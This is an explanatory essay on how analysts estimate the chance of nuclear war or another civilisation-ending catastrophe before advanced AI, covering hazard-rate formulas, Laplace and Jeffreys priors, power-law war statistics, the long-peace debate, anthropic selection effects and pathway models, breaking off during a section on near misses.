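# The chance of a civilisation-ending war or catastrophe before advanced AI: how it is estimated and what prediction markets say

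## What the question asks and the terms it needs

The question is how likely a nuclear war or another global catastrophe is to happen before advanced artificial intelligence (AI) exists. Advanced AI here means AI that can do nearly all intellectual work at least as well as human experts. The probability depends on when such AI first exists and when a sufficiently large catastrophe strikes, if one ever does, and both dates are unknown.

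There is little research on the chance of catastrophe. In *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War*, Baum, de Neufville and Barrett (2018) searched for earlier attempts to model or quantify the probability of nuclear war and found only a handful from the seven decades that nuclear weapons had existed.

Treating the question as a race can also mislead, because the event that comes first may not prevent the other. A single nuclear weapon fired at a warship before advanced AI exists would leave every chip factory standing. So we need to distinguish the claims that someone will use nuclear weapons, that civilisation will collapse, and that nobody will ever build advanced AI. Strong evidence that someone will use nuclear weapons can be very weak evidence that nobody will ever build advanced AI.

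### The ladder of events

It helps to arrange the possible events as a ladder, from the mildest to the most severe:

1. Nuclear use: a hostile detonation of at least one nuclear weapon. A test explosion does not count.
2. Ten million dead: nuclear weapons kill at least 10 million people.
3. Ten per cent of humanity dead: roughly 800 million people at today's population, within five years. If the cause can be anything (a pandemic, say), the event is a global catastrophe.
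4. Collapse: the loss of industrial civilisation across most of the world, with survivors.
5. Permanent halt: extinction, or a collapse from which no civilisation able to build AI ever recovers.

The death-toll thresholds are far apart. *Nuclear weapons*, a guide from the careers-advice group 80,000 Hours, cites an estimate that one 800-kiloton warhead over New York could kill up to about 2 million people. Killing 10 million would therefore take roughly five such strikes on very dense cities, or fewer strikes followed by famine. Killing 800 million would take hundreds of strikes, or a severe nuclear winter, in which soot from burning cities blocks sunlight and harvests fail.

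"Nuclear war" covers more than one of these rungs. Baum and colleagues define it as one state attacking another with nuclear weapons, which excludes a terrorist bomb or an accidental detonation unless it sets off a war between states. The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran a large forecasting tournament in 2022, avoided the phrase so that nobody had to decide which attacks amount to wars, and it counted the use of nuclear weapons by terrorists. Scouras (2019), in *Nuclear War as a Global Catastrophic Risk*, notes that some nuclear wars could cause few casualties, such as a demonstration strike or a few high-altitude detonations. He still argues for including small wars in the analysis, because each makes a larger one more likely.

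Published estimates of nuclear risk don't all measure the same event. The 80,000 Hours guide lists eight estimates made since 2000, ranging from 0.28% to 2.2% a year. The lowest is for a "nuclear exchange" and the highest is for a nuclear attack anywhere in the world, so the difference in events explains part of the eightfold gap, but not all of it. The same list gives 0.40% a year for a nuclear detonation by a state that kills at least one person, and 0.54% for a nuclear weapon killing more than a thousand. The estimate for the deadlier event is higher partly because it includes terrorists, and presumably also because different people answered in a different year.

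Asking one group about several levels of severity removes much of that noise. In the 2022 tournament, the median superforecaster (a person with a record of unusually accurate forecasts in scored tournaments) estimated a 4% chance by 2030 of a single nuclear use killing over 1,000 people, a 0.5% chance of nuclear weapons killing a tenth of humanity, and a 0.001% chance of nuclear weapons causing human extinction. A headline could call any of the three "the risk of nuclear war", even though the first is 4,000 times the last.

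The top two rungs are the hardest to tell apart. Scouras argues that nuclear war could kill billions and set civilisation back centuries, but that no credible scenario leaves too few people to repopulate the earth. A reader commenting on the essay *Nuclear war is unlikely to cause human extinction* objected that survivors might lose industrial technology for good, which would be about as bad as extinction, though the reader thought this fairly unlikely too. For AI, the important difference is between a delay of centuries and a permanent loss, because somebody may still build it after a delay.

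### What a probability means for an event that happens once

A probability can be a frequency, the share of cases in which something happens. Frequencies suit dice and road deaths but fit badly here, because the years between now and advanced AI will occur only once. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* calls this the problem of the single case. Even a fair coin, if tossed exactly once, comes up heads either 0% or 100% of the time. Richard von Mises, a leading frequentist, accepted this limit and held that the "probability of death" of one particular person has no meaning at all.

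The other reading treats probability as a degree of belief, which can be measured by betting prices. A person's probability for an event is the price at which they would either buy or sell a bet that pays 1 if the event happens and nothing otherwise. Someone who thinks 5 cents is a fair price for a bet that pays a dollar if nuclear weapons are used gives nuclear use a probability of 5%. Nobody has to place the bet, so the definition also works for events after which winnings would be difficult to collect.

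Degrees of belief are personal, but someone whose beliefs break the rules of probability can be led into bets that lose money whatever happens. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book. One rule is that a deadlier version of an event can never be more likely than the event itself. Suppose someone breaks this rule by charging 5 cents for a bet that pays a dollar if a nuclear weapon is used, and paying 6 cents for a bet that pays a dollar if nuclear weapons kill ten million people. A trader buys the first bet from them and sells them the second, gaining a cent. The trader keeps that cent if no weapon is used, because neither bet pays, and if ten million people die, because the payouts cancel. If a weapon is used and fewer people die, the trader also collects a dollar.

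Probabilities can be consistent with one another and still be unrealistic, so forecasters also test for calibration. Of all the events to which a well-calibrated person gives a 5% chance, about one in twenty should happen. A single war or peaceful decade can hardly confirm or refute a 5% forecast, but a person's long record of forecasts on other subjects is some evidence of how reliable their forecasts are.

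In practice, people use both readings together. They start with the frequency and adjust it, sometimes by a lot, for what they know about the particular case. Baum and colleagues illustrate this with baseball. The Cleveland Indians had won two World Series in 114 years, a frequency of 1.8% a year, but bookmakers gave them about a 17% chance for 2018 because the team was good that year.

Numerical estimates are useful even for something this uncertain, because verbal ones are easily misread. *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (Williams, Karger and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of the Bay of Pigs. The US Joint Chiefs of Staff put the invasion's chance of success at 30% and described this to President Kennedy as "a fair chance"; Kennedy reportedly took the odds to be favourable. The paper also cites a survey in which readers took "a real possibility" to mean anything from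 20% to 80%. Williams and colleagues concede that numbers can mislead too, because people tend to read more certainty into a figure than its author had.

### The annual rate

Forecasts cover different periods, so comparing them requires a common unit. The usual one is the annual rate, or hazard rate: the probability that the event happens in a given year if it has not happened before. Call it *h*. The chance of getting through one year is 1 − *h*, and the chance of getting through *T* years in a row, at a constant rate, is that number multiplied by itself *T* times. The chance of at least one event is what remains:

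P = 1 − (1 − h)^T

Run backwards, the formula turns a forecast for a period into a yearly figure:

h = 1 − (1 − P)^(1/T)

Williams and colleagues surveyed experts in 2024, and their median estimate was a 5% chance of ten million nuclear deaths by 2045. That leaves a 95% chance of avoiding them over 21 years. If the risk is the same every year, the chance of avoiding them in a given year is the 21st root of 0.95, or about 0.9976, so the annual risk is about 0.24%. Dividing 5% by 21 gives nearly the same answer, but this shortcut is inaccurate for larger numbers. A 1% annual risk over a century gives a 63% chance of the event, not 100%.

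Baum and colleagues write the formula as 1 − exp(−λt), where λ is the average number of events per year and t is the number of years. The result differs slightly from treating λ as a yearly probability, because an average can count two wars in one year. At λ = 0.1, the chance of at least one event in a year is 9.5% rather than 10%. At the rates people usually propose for nuclear war, the difference is lost to rounding.

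The assumption of a constant rate matters much more. The rate presumably rises and falls with tension. If so, the chance of getting through the period is the product of the chances of getting through each year, and many different sets of yearly rates can give the same total risk. A 5% risk over 21 years could mean 0.24% every year, or 5% in one crisis year and zero in the other twenty. If advanced AI arrives after five years, the chance that the event comes first is 1.2% in the first case. In the second case, it is 5% if the crisis year comes before AI and zero if it comes after.

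### Contracts and forecasting platforms

Prediction markets let people trade the philosophers' bet. On Polymarket, one such exchange, a dollar of collateral creates one Yes share and one No share in a stated event. The correct share pays a dollar and the other pays nothing, so a Yes price of 22 cents implies a probability of roughly 22%. A trader who believes the true probability is 30% expects to get back 30 cents for every 22 spent, and buying Yes pushes its price up. Someone who believes it is 10% would buy No at about 78 cents. Traders deal with one another rather than with a bookmaker, and they can sell before the event is decided. In many of these markets, settlement begins when someone proposes an outcome and posts a bond behind it, after which others have a set period to dispute it.

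A forecasting platform involves no trading. Metaculus, one of the best known, asks its users directly for a probability and publishes the median, with more weight on recent answers. Users earn points for accuracy, and in some tournaments prize money, under a scoring rule that gives them the best expected score when they enter the probability they believe. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* illustrates this with a die. Someone who believes that a six has a 17% chance can expect an average score of −0.45 for entering 17%, but −0.54 for entering 5% and −0.51 for 30%. However, the platform accepts nothing below 0.1%, so a forecaster who puts nuclear extinction by 2030 at 0.001% would have to enter a number at least a hundred times higher.

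Both depend on resolution criteria, the written rules for deciding whether the answer was yes or no. Metaculus compares them to a legal contract. They are fairly easy to write for nuclear use, harder for a death toll and very hard for collapse. Metaculus gives "When will the United States collapse?" as an example of a badly posed question.

### Why the length of the wait matters

Arguments about nuclear risk tend to focus on the yearly rate, but the chance of a catastrophe before advanced AI depends about as much on how many years away advanced AI is. The table applies the conversion formula to four constant yearly rates, chosen only for illustration, and four waiting times.

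| Annual rate | 5 years | 10 years | 20 years | 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 1.0% | 2.0% | 4.9% |
| 0.25% | 1.2% | 2.5% | 4.9% | 11.8% |
| 1% | 4.9% | 9.6% | 18.2% | 39.5% |
| 2% | 9.6% | 18.3% | 33.2% | 63.6% |

The figure 4.9% appears three times because a dangerous world that builds advanced AI in five years has the same risk of catastrophe first as a much calmer one that takes twenty years, or a very calm one that takes fifty. Two people who agree entirely about nuclear weapons can still give estimates that differ by a factor of ten, because one expects advanced AI soon and the other does not. Scouras notes that even a small yearly risk makes catastrophe nearly certain eventually if it does not fall.

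The rate of catastrophe and the wait for advanced AI may also affect each other, which the simple formula leaves out. Forecasters in the 2022 tournament listed AI's effect on nuclear risk among their uncertainties. If rivalry over AI raises tension between nuclear powers, the years before advanced AI arrives could be more dangerous than average.

### The steps of the estimate

Putting these pieces together takes eight steps, in this order:

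1. Define the event, by choosing a rung of the ladder and a period.
2. Count the historical record, to get a base rate: how often events of the chosen kind have happened.
3. Model the paths to war, from a crisis or a false alarm to the first weapon and then to many.
4. Question forecasters, and check how far their records justify trust.
5. Add the other catastrophes, such as pandemics and volcanic eruptions, without counting the same disaster twice.
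6. Read the market prices, and correct them for whatever separates a price from a probability.
7. Ask whether the catastrophe would stop AI, delay it or leave it largely untouched.
8. Combine the yearly risk with the range of dates at which advanced AI might arrive.

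## Estimating the yearly risk of nuclear war from history

The United States dropped two nuclear weapons on Japan in August 1945, and nobody has used one in war since. By the end of 2026, that makes 81 years without a nuclear attack. Dividing zero attacks by 81 years gives a yearly risk of zero, which can't be right, because an event can be possible even if it hasn't happened in that time. Statisticians have standard methods for estimating a rate above zero from such a record. These methods give different estimates even for the same years, and the choice of what to count affects the estimate even more.

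### From a clean record to a yearly rate

The oldest method is the rule of succession, which the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out in the eighteenth century. It assumes that the annual rate *h* is the same every year and that, before anyone looks at the record, every value of *h* from 0 to 1 is equally plausible. (Statisticians call such a starting belief a prior.) For any given *h*, the chance of 81 clean years in a row is (1 − *h*)^81. Weighting each possible rate by that probability shifts belief towards low rates, because a high rate would almost never leave 81 clean years. The estimate is the average of *h* under the new weights, with both integrals running from 0 to 1:

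∫ h(1 − h)^81 dh ÷ ∫ (1 − h)^81 dh = 1/(82 × 83) ÷ 1/82 = 1/83 ≈ 1.2% a year

For *s* attacks in *n* years, the same steps give (s + 1)/(n + 2), as if the record had two extra years, one with a nuclear attack and one without.

The estimated chance of *m* more years without nuclear use is 82/(82 + *m*). For the next ten years that is 82/92, which leaves 10/92, or about 11%, for at least one nuclear use. Compounding 1.2% over ten years would give slightly more, 11.4%, because it holds the yearly risk fixed, whereas each further year without nuclear use would lower the estimate a little.

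Harold Jeffreys, a British geophysicist and statistician, proposed a different prior, proportional to 1/√(h(1 − h)), which puts more weight on rates close to 0 and close to 1. It has the advantage of leading to the same conclusions whether the risk is measured as a yearly probability or on another scale, such as odds. It adds half a year with an attack and half a year without one to the record, instead of a full year of each, so the estimate is 0.5/82, or about 0.6% a year. The estimate for the next ten years is about 5.6%.

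Neither prior describes well what a sensible person would have believed in 1945, because both imply a 50% chance of nuclear use in the first year. Laplace's prior gives only a 1 in 82 chance of getting through 81 years without nuclear use. Jeffreys' prior gives about a 6% chance, which makes the actual record less surprising and is some reason to prefer its lower estimate.

The rule of three uses no prior. It finds the yearly risk *h* at which 81 years without nuclear war would have only a 5% chance of occurring, by solving (1 − *h*)^81 = 0.05. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small *h* the logarithm of 1 − *h* is about −*h*, so *h* is about 3/81, or 3.7% (the exact solution is 3.6%). This is an upper bound and a poor best guess, since a rate of 0.01% would fit the record even better. Saying that the true rate has a 95% probability of being below 3.7% would require a prior,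 although Laplace's gives nearly the same number.

All of these calculations assume that the risk was the same in 1962, the year of the Cuban missile crisis, as in 1995. They leave out near misses and the growth in the number of nuclear-armed states from one to nine.

### Which years, and which event

The table applies the two formulas to several versions of the record. The figure of ten crisis years is invented, because people disagree about what counts as a crisis.

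| Record of nuclear use | Years with an attack | Laplace | Jeffreys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since August 1945 | 0 of 81 | 1.2% | 0.6% |
| With 1945 included | 1 of 82 | 2.4% | 1.8% |
| Since the first Soviet test, in 1949 | 0 of 77 | 1.3% | 0.6% |
| Crisis years only, if there were ten | 0 of 10 | 8.3% | 4.5% |

Counting the 1945 bombings as a nuclear war doubles Laplace's estimate and triples Jeffreys'. The reason to count them is that they happened. But only the United States had nuclear weapons and Japan could not retaliate, so the bombings are weak evidence about a crisis between two nuclear powers. The record since the bombings therefore seems the better starting point, though beginning just after the only two nuclear attacks in history makes the estimated risk lower.

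Restricting the record to crisis years raises the estimated risk in such a year to about 8%. Spread over all 81 years, that is 1.0% a year, close to the original figure. Applying Laplace's rule to the 71 calm years as well gives 1/73, or 1.4%, for each of them. The average over all years then rises to 2.2%, almost double the original figure, without any new evidence. This happens because each use of the rule adds an imaginary attack to the record, and when the record has no real attacks, the imaginary ones largely determine the estimate.

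The choice of event is a bigger problem than the choice of years. The 81 years without nuclear use were also 81 years without a nuclear war that killed ten million people, a tenth of humanity, or everyone, so Laplace's rule gives each of these a risk of 1.2% a year. These estimates can't all be right unless every nuclear attack ends in extinction, so 1.2% is not a sound estimate of the yearly risk of a war that ends civilisation.

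It is safer to apply the rule to the mildest event and then multiply by the share of such events that become much worse. The 2022 superforecasters' figures, 4% for an attack killing over 1,000 people and 0.5% for one killing a tenth of humanity, suggest a share of about one in eight. Multiplying by that share turns Laplace's 1.2% a year into 0.15% for an attack killing a tenth of humanity, and Jeffreys' 0.6% into 0.08%. The rate for collapse would be lower still. The one-in-eight share is a judgement, because no country has ever used a nuclear weapon against an enemy that also had them. The only historical evidence about how large wars become is from wars fought mainly with other weapons.

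### How large past wars were, and how often they came

The British meteorologist Lewis Fry Richardson claimed that wars between states begin at random at a constant average rate. He also claimed that their sizes follow a power law, which means that very large wars are rare but much more common than the size of a typical war would suggest. Clauset tested both claims on 95 wars that began between 1823 and 2003 in *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (2019). A new war began every 1.91 years on average, and the gaps between wars were consistent with a constant rate. The sizes of the 51 wars with at least 7,061 battle deaths fitted a power law in which the probability of a war with *x* battle deaths is proportional to x^−1.53.

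With that exponent, the chance that a war kills more than x soldiers falls as x^−0.53. Making the threshold ten times higher divides the chance by 10^0.53, or about 3.4. So roughly three in ten of the wars that kill at least 100,000 soldiers kill at least a million, and roughly three in ten of those kill at least ten million.

A distribution like this is heavy-tailed, unlike that of human height, where nobody is twice as tall as the average. Clauset imagines a United States where height follows a power law with the same average as now. About 180 million Americans would be 17 centimetres tall, 10,000 would be as tall as a giraffe, and one would be as tall as the Empire State Building. Someone measuring Americans one at a time would see long runs of tiny people and could easily conclude that giants had died out.

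The fit also gives a rate for wars as large as the Second World War, which had about 16.6 million battle deaths (the total including civilians was several times higher). A war that passes 7,061 deaths has a 1.6% chance of becoming that large ((16.6 million ÷ 7,061)^−0.53). Just over half of all wars pass 7,061, and a new war starts every 1.91 years, so the chance of a war that large is about 0.46% a year, or 37% a century. Clauset fits many models to resampled versions of the data and gets 43% a century, or about 0.6% a year.

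If the same law held for wars larger than any so far, three in ten of the wars at least as large as the Second World War would cause at least ten times as many battle deaths as that war did, which is at least 166 million. No recorded war tests this, and the law must fail at some point because a war's deaths can't exceed the world's population. But with a heavy tail, the largest event so far is a bad guide to the largest possible one, and a war that breaks the record may do so by a wide margin.

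*On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts* (Cirillo and Taleb, 2015) goes much further back, covering 565 conflicts since AD 1 that each killed more than 3,000 people, including civil wars and some of the killing by dictatorships. The tail of its data is a little thinner than Clauset's (about one in five conflicts above a high threshold reaches at least ten times that threshold), but still so heavy that the average size of a conflict looks infinite. The sample average never settles down, because the next very large war can always pull it up. The true average must be finite, since the world's population limits how many people a war can kill.

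To estimate the true average death toll, Cirillo and Taleb stretched the scale of deaths so that 7.2 billion, the world population at the time, became infinity. They fitted the tail on the stretched scale, then converted back. For conflicts that killed at least 145,000 people after adjusting for population growth, the average in the data was 17.7 million deaths and the estimated true average was 36.9 million. Most of the gap comes from wars worse than any on record, which a sample of this size would usually miss. The estimate therefore depends on the assumption that the tail keeps its shape far beyond the observed wars. Errors in the old death tolls have a limited effect on how heavy the tail appears. The toll of the An Lushan rebellion in eighth-century China, usually put at 13 million, could be ten times too high, but in 100,000 trials that each randomly removed up to a tenth of the larger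 conflicts, the tail stayed extremely heavy over 99% of the time.

Their waiting times depend heavily on whether one counts deaths or shares of humanity. Conflicts that killed at least ten million people came every 133 years on average, which implies a risk of about 0.75% a year. Scaling every death toll up to today's population shortens the wait to 52 years, or about 1.9% a year. Clauset objects to scaling because the world's population has grown so much that dividing by it almost always makes violence appear to decline, and because there's little evidence that war deaths grow in proportion to population. His objection is fair if the aim is to find out whether people have become more peaceful, but the share of humanity that dies is presumably more relevant to the survival of civilisation. The Second World War killed about 3% of humanity. The worst conflict in the data by that measure, China's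 Three Kingdoms period, killed up to 19%, but over decades, so it would not meet a threshold of a tenth of humanity dying within five years.

### Has war become less likely?

No two great powers have fought a full-scale war with each other since 1945, or at least not since the Korean War. The historian John Gaddis named this the long peace. The psychologist Steven Pinker argued in *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011) that it is part of a broader decline in violence. If Pinker is right about war, estimates based on the long historical record overstate the present risk.

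Clauset tested the idea by simulating histories that kept the start dates of the 95 wars but gave each war a size drawn at random from the historical sizes. He defined large wars as the deadliest quarter, those with at least 26,625 battle deaths. There were 19 of them between 1823 and 1939, one every 6.2 years, and only five between 1940 and 2003, one every 12.8 years. But 62% of the simulated histories contained a stretch at least as long and at least as peaceful, even though every simulated war had the same chance of being large. Clauset then projected the post-war pattern forwards and found that it would have to last about another hundred years before anyone could distinguish it from luck by the usual statistical standard.

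Clauset concludes that any change in the underlying process after 1945 can't have been dramatic. This seems too strong. The rate of large wars roughly halved, and a test that needs another century of data to detect a halving can hardly rule one out.

Cirillo and Taleb reach a similar conclusion with a simpler argument. Conflicts with at least five million dead came every 93 years on average, so sixty years without one is little evidence that the risk has fallen. In *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020) they add that comparing average deaths from year to year makes the risk look smaller than it is. *No peace in our time?*, a forum essay on their work, points out that the figures scaled to today's population support them less well. Those figures predict a conflict with ten million dead every few decades, and arguably none has happened since 1945. If the average wait is 52 years, the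 chance of a 70-year gap is about one in four. Such a gap is mildly surprising, but the essay concludes only that their paper failed to disprove the long peace.

The political scientist Bear Braumoeller also reached a sceptical conclusion, using different methods, in *Only the Dead* (2019). According to a review in Law & Liberty, he calculated that the long peace was only slightly less likely to happen by chance than the two world wars were. *Trends in International Warfare*, a summary of the research behind the book, reports that extremely lethal wars are no less likely than in the 1930s, but that how often states start conflicts depends strongly on the international order of the time. If so, an average over two centuries could be much too high or much too low for the next twenty years.

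In *Fooled by Belligerence*, a reply to an earlier essay by Taleb, Pinker says his critics attack a claim he didn't make. He presented the long peace as a fact about wars among great powers and developed countries, not as a forecast. His evidence that it is more than luck comes from changes other than the number of wars. Territorial conquest had almost vanished, conscription and military spending as a share of the economy had fallen, and developed countries no longer planned for war with one another. A run of luck would not explain these changes. Some of them have since reversed, most obviously with Russia's attempt to annex large parts of Ukraine.

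The two sides are partly measuring different things. Clauset's test covers all wars between states, so it would find no change if great powers had stopped fighting while other countries fought more, a possibility Clauset raises himself. Pinker's narrower category is more relevant to nuclear risk, but it contains too few wars for statistics to show much. If the yearly chance of a great-power war is 1%, 81 peaceful years have a 44% chance of occurring. If it is 0.2%, they have an 85% chance. The long peace is less than twice as likely at the lower rate, so anyone who had good reason to believe in the higher rate beforehand should still mostly believe in it. The peace is strong evidence against a rate of 5%, which would give it only a 1.6% chance.

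Pinker also grants that war may have become less likely while the worst possible war has become more destructive, and both probably happened. Fewer wars between major powers would then reduce the chance of nuclear use, but a war that did start would be no less likely to grow very large.

### How a small war becomes a large one

Braumoeller argued that war has far more potential to escalate than most people realise, according to the Modern War Institute at West Point. In *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars*, Clauset, Walter and colleagues (2025) measured that potential by dividing each year's battle deaths by the previous year's, for civil and interstate wars from 1946 to 2008. A ratio of 2 means that the fighting became twice as deadly. In civil wars the most common ratio was 1, meaning no change, partly because some of the underlying figures were totals divided evenly across the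 years. Otherwise, rises and falls were about equally common, and very big changes in both directions occurred more often than one might expect. In any further year of a war, there is a 10% risk that it becomes about twice as deadly and a 1% risk that it becomes ten or more times as deadly.

They then simulated civil wars, drawing each war's duration, first-year deaths and an escalation ratio for each later year from the historical data. The simulated wars closely matched the real ones in size. When the researchers left out escalation and just multiplied first-year deaths by duration, the match was poor. Large civil wars also tend to de-escalate, perhaps because one country has only so many people and resources to fight with. Clauset and colleagues found no such tendency in wars between states, which are as likely to grow as to shrink, whatever their size.

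The evidence for interstate wars is thinner, with 97 year-to-year changes from 18 wars. The model reproduced the historical war sizes only after the first year was made 20 times deadlier than in a civil war and escalation twice as fast, and these adjustments were chosen because they produced that fit.

The forecasts cover only civil wars and are extremely wide. For a hypothetical civil war starting in 2025 or 2060, the most likely toll is around 10,000 battle deaths in the United States or Nigeria and around 50,000 in China or India. In all four countries, most of the probability lies between 1,000 and 1,000,000 deaths. The forecasts for three wars under way in 2008, in Turkey, Ethiopia and Myanmar, are similarly wide.

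The paper supports Scouras's case for including small wars in the analysis. If the yearly changes are independent, a war that lasts five years has about a 4% chance of at least one tenfold jump, and nothing in the data suggests that the risk of such a jump falls as a war between states grows. These results don't give a probability of nuclear war, because the data contain no nuclear attacks and yearly totals can't describe an escalation that takes hours.

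### Would survivors see a clean record anyway?

The estimates so far may rely too heavily on the 81 years without a nuclear war. If a nuclear war had killed everyone, nobody would be here to count the years, so perhaps anyone able to read the record would find no nuclear war in it, however high the risk had been.

Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, developed this argument mainly for natural hazards such as supervolcanoes. In their example, an eruption has a 50% chance of happening in a given period, and humanity has a 10% chance of surviving it. Imagine 1,000 planets like Earth. The eruption strikes 500 of them and leaves survivors on 50. Together with the 500 lucky planets, that makes 550 where someone can study the past. Only 50 of these, one in eleven, have an eruption in their record. The inhabitants would put the chance at 9%, when it was really 50%, or 5.5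 times as high. In general, if *P* is the true chance and *Q* the chance of surviving, the record understates *P* by a factor of

(1 − P + PQ) / Q

The factor grows without limit as *Q* approaches zero. Ćirković and colleagues conclude that the historical record can't support any confidence about the frequency of events that would certainly have killed everyone.

Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, argues that this reasoning leaves out half of the evidence. Survivors do see fewer eruptions than the true chance would suggest, but their long survival is itself evidence that eruptions are rare, and the two effects cancel. Suppose humanity has a 10% chance of surviving an eruption and has lived through eleven periods with exactly one. If the chance of an eruption were 50% per period, the probability of this record would be 11 × 0.5^11 × 0.1, or about 0.05%. If the chance were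 1/11, it would be 11 × (1/11) × (10/11)^10 × 0.1, or about 3.9%. The 0.1 is in both products, so it doesn't affect the comparison. The record is about 72 times more likely under the lower rate, which is also the rate one gets by simply counting eruptions.

Thomas defends the same conclusion with a story about Jack, who lives on Earth, and Jill, who lives on Mars and would have existed whatever happened on Earth. Jill estimates the eruption rate by counting eruptions in Earth's geological record, much as she would estimate the bias of a coin. Jack has the same record. The only thing he knows that Jill doesn't is that he is Jack, which is no evidence about volcanoes, so he should reach the same estimate. Thomas argues that Jack's estimate should depend only on the evidence he has, even though he could never have found a fatal eruption in his past.

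This depends on how one reasons about one's own existence. Some philosophers hold that finding oneself alive favours theories on which many people exist, or that learning which person one is favours theories on which few do. Either view could undo the cancellation. Thomas admits that these choices are contentious, but finds it hard to believe that estimating a coin's bias should depend on how many people the tosses bring into existence. That seems right, at least as a default. Thomas also reworks two other well-known analyses, a 2019 estimate of humanity's natural extinction rate and a 2005 estimate of cosmic disasters, and finds that the selection effect disappears from both once all the evidence is included. Part of the original worry remains. A record with zero events probably understates the true rate, because no rate can be lower than zero. The same is true of a coin that has landed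 tails on all of a thousand tosses, and Laplace's and Jeffreys' formulas already address this problem.

Even if Thomas is wrong, the correction for nuclear war is small, because most nuclear wars would leave many survivors. In the forum discussion *Nuclear war anthropics*, one commenter notes that if wars with survivors were common, many people would be living after one, so selection can't easily explain why we aren't. Another replies that a war could leave far fewer people able to ask the question, and guesses that one with a billion deaths would cut their number to a tenth.

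That guess can be used to adjust Laplace's estimate. For small yearly risks, the selection argument counts each year without a nuclear attack as only *Q* of a year, where *Q* is now the average share of potential observers who remain after an attack. If one attack in eight leads to a war that removes nine-tenths of them, and the other attacks remove hardly anyone, *Q* is about 0.89. The 81 years then count as 72, and Laplace's estimate rises from 1.2% to about 1.35% a year. Switching from Laplace's prior to Jeffreys' changes the estimate far more.

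## Estimating the risk step by step, from crisis to nuclear war

Nuclear powers have gone through crises, false alarms and some direct fighting with one another, and pathway models use that experience. These models split the route to nuclear war into steps, estimate the probability of each step given that the earlier ones have happened (a conditional probability), and multiply the results. The approach comes from engineering. Martin Hellman, an engineer at Stanford, notes that it has made nuclear reactors and space systems safer, partly by revealing unforeseen failures.

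*Reducing the Risk of Nuclear War* (Bunn, 2026) divides the path to nuclear war into peace, crisis, conflict and nuclear use. The table adds a large nuclear exchange as a last step. The table's estimates are invented. One of the other two columns halves them all, and the other doubles them.

| Step | Estimate | All halved | All doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| A serious crisis in a given year | 5% | 2.5% | 10% |
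| Fighting, given a crisis | 20% | 10% | 40% |
| First nuclear use, given fighting | 20% | 10% | 40% |
| A large exchange, given first use | 25% | 12.5% | 50% |
| Large exchange in a given year | 0.05% | 0.003% | 0.8% |

Few people could say with confidence whether the chance of fighting in a crisis is 10% or 40%. If each of the four steps is uncertain by that same factor of four, the highest estimate of the overall risk is 256 times the lowest.

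Some of these errors would normally cancel. Suppose each true value is either half or double the estimate, with equal probability and independently of the others. Then the final estimate is within a factor of four of the truth seven times in eight. It is also too low on average, because doubling a number adds more than halving it takes away. The average of 0.5 and 2 is 1.25, so over four steps the true risk averages 1.25^4, or about 2.4, times the estimate. With this much doubt about the estimates, the expected yearly risk is therefore about 0.12%, not 0.05%.

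### Three models of how a war could start

In 2008 Hellman applied the method to a war between the United States and Russia that grows out of something like the Cuban missile crisis. Baum and colleagues set out the inputs. Hellman counted three events in about 50 years that could have started such a crisis: the one in 1962, President Reagan's threat of a new naval blockade of Cuba, and NATO's missile defence system in eastern Europe. That makes 0.06 a year. One of the three became a full crisis, so the next input is a third. There is no record of how often such a crisis leads to nuclear use, or how often nuclear use leads to full-scale war, and Hellman gave each a range of 10% to 50%:

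0.06 × 0.33 × (0.1 to 0.5) × (0.1 to 0.5) = 0.02% to 0.5% a year

Hellman compares this to living among 200 to 5,000 nuclear power plants. He calls it a lower bound because it covers only one way deterrence could fail, though that holds only if the inputs are right. The last two inputs are the weakest, since they are guesses and produce the whole 25-fold range. The first two are weaker than they look, because three events in 50 years, a third of which became crises, amount to one crisis in 50 years. The number of starting events therefore cancels out, and the historical part of the estimate rests on the 1962 crisis alone.

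A war could also start by mistake. *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) models a war in which American or Russian leaders mistake a false alarm for a real attack and launch what they believe is a counterattack. In the American system, a signal from one type of sensor leads operators to investigate. If a second type of sensor confirms it, officers hold a threat assessment. If they are highly confident that the attack is real, they brief the president, who may have anything from half an hour to almost no time to decide.

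Between 1977 and 1983, the American system produced between 43 and 255 first-stage alarms a year, and either none or two at the second stage. No alarm is known to have reached the third stage in the United States, but one did in Russia in 1995, when a Norwegian scientific rocket looked like an American missile and President Yeltsin had to consider a response. Barrett and colleagues combined these figures with the chance that an alarm happens during a crisis, which they estimated using Hellman's count.

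The model was run 10,000 times with inputs drawn from ranges. The median risk was 0.9% a year and the mean was 2%, with a 90% interval from 0.02% to 7%. About half of the risk came from calm periods. If leaders would never believe an alarm outside a crisis, the median falls to 0.3%.

The weakest input is the probability that a leader who receives a convincing false alarm will launch. Barrett and colleagues used Laplace's prior, which gives an average probability of one in three after one known case and no launch. That figure provides very little information about how leaders behave. Elsewhere in the model, the prior means that halving the rate of false alarms reduces the risk by less than half, because fewer alarms provide less evidence that the system can filter them out. The alarm data are also old, because the American military stopped publishing them in the mid-1980s.

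In a 2018 model with 14 scenarios, Baum and colleagues tried to cover every route to nuclear war between any states. In six scenarios, a state strikes first on purpose after a crisis, a proxy war or a direct war escalates, deliberately or inadvertently. In the other eight, a state wrongly believes that it is under nuclear attack. Four of these begin with a real explosion that isn't an act of war, such as an accident or a terrorist bomb, and four with a false alarm. The total risk is the rate of threats times the chance that a threat leads to a first strike, plus the rate of false beliefs times the chance that one leads to a mistaken retaliation.

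The model uses 60 historical incidents, including the Second World War, but produces no numerical estimate. That would require judging how close each incident came to nuclear war, which Baum and colleagues thought would involve too much guesswork. They note that some specialists believe many incidents came very close, while others believe none has done so since 1945.

### Near misses

President Kennedy reportedly put the chance of nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis at one in three, a figure Bunn repeats as Kennedy's guess. If it refers to full-scale war, it is above Hellman's range, which has a maximum of 25% for the last two steps together. With one crisis in 50 years, Kennedy's estimate implies a yearly risk of 0.67%, while an estimate of 1% for the same crisis implies 0.02%.

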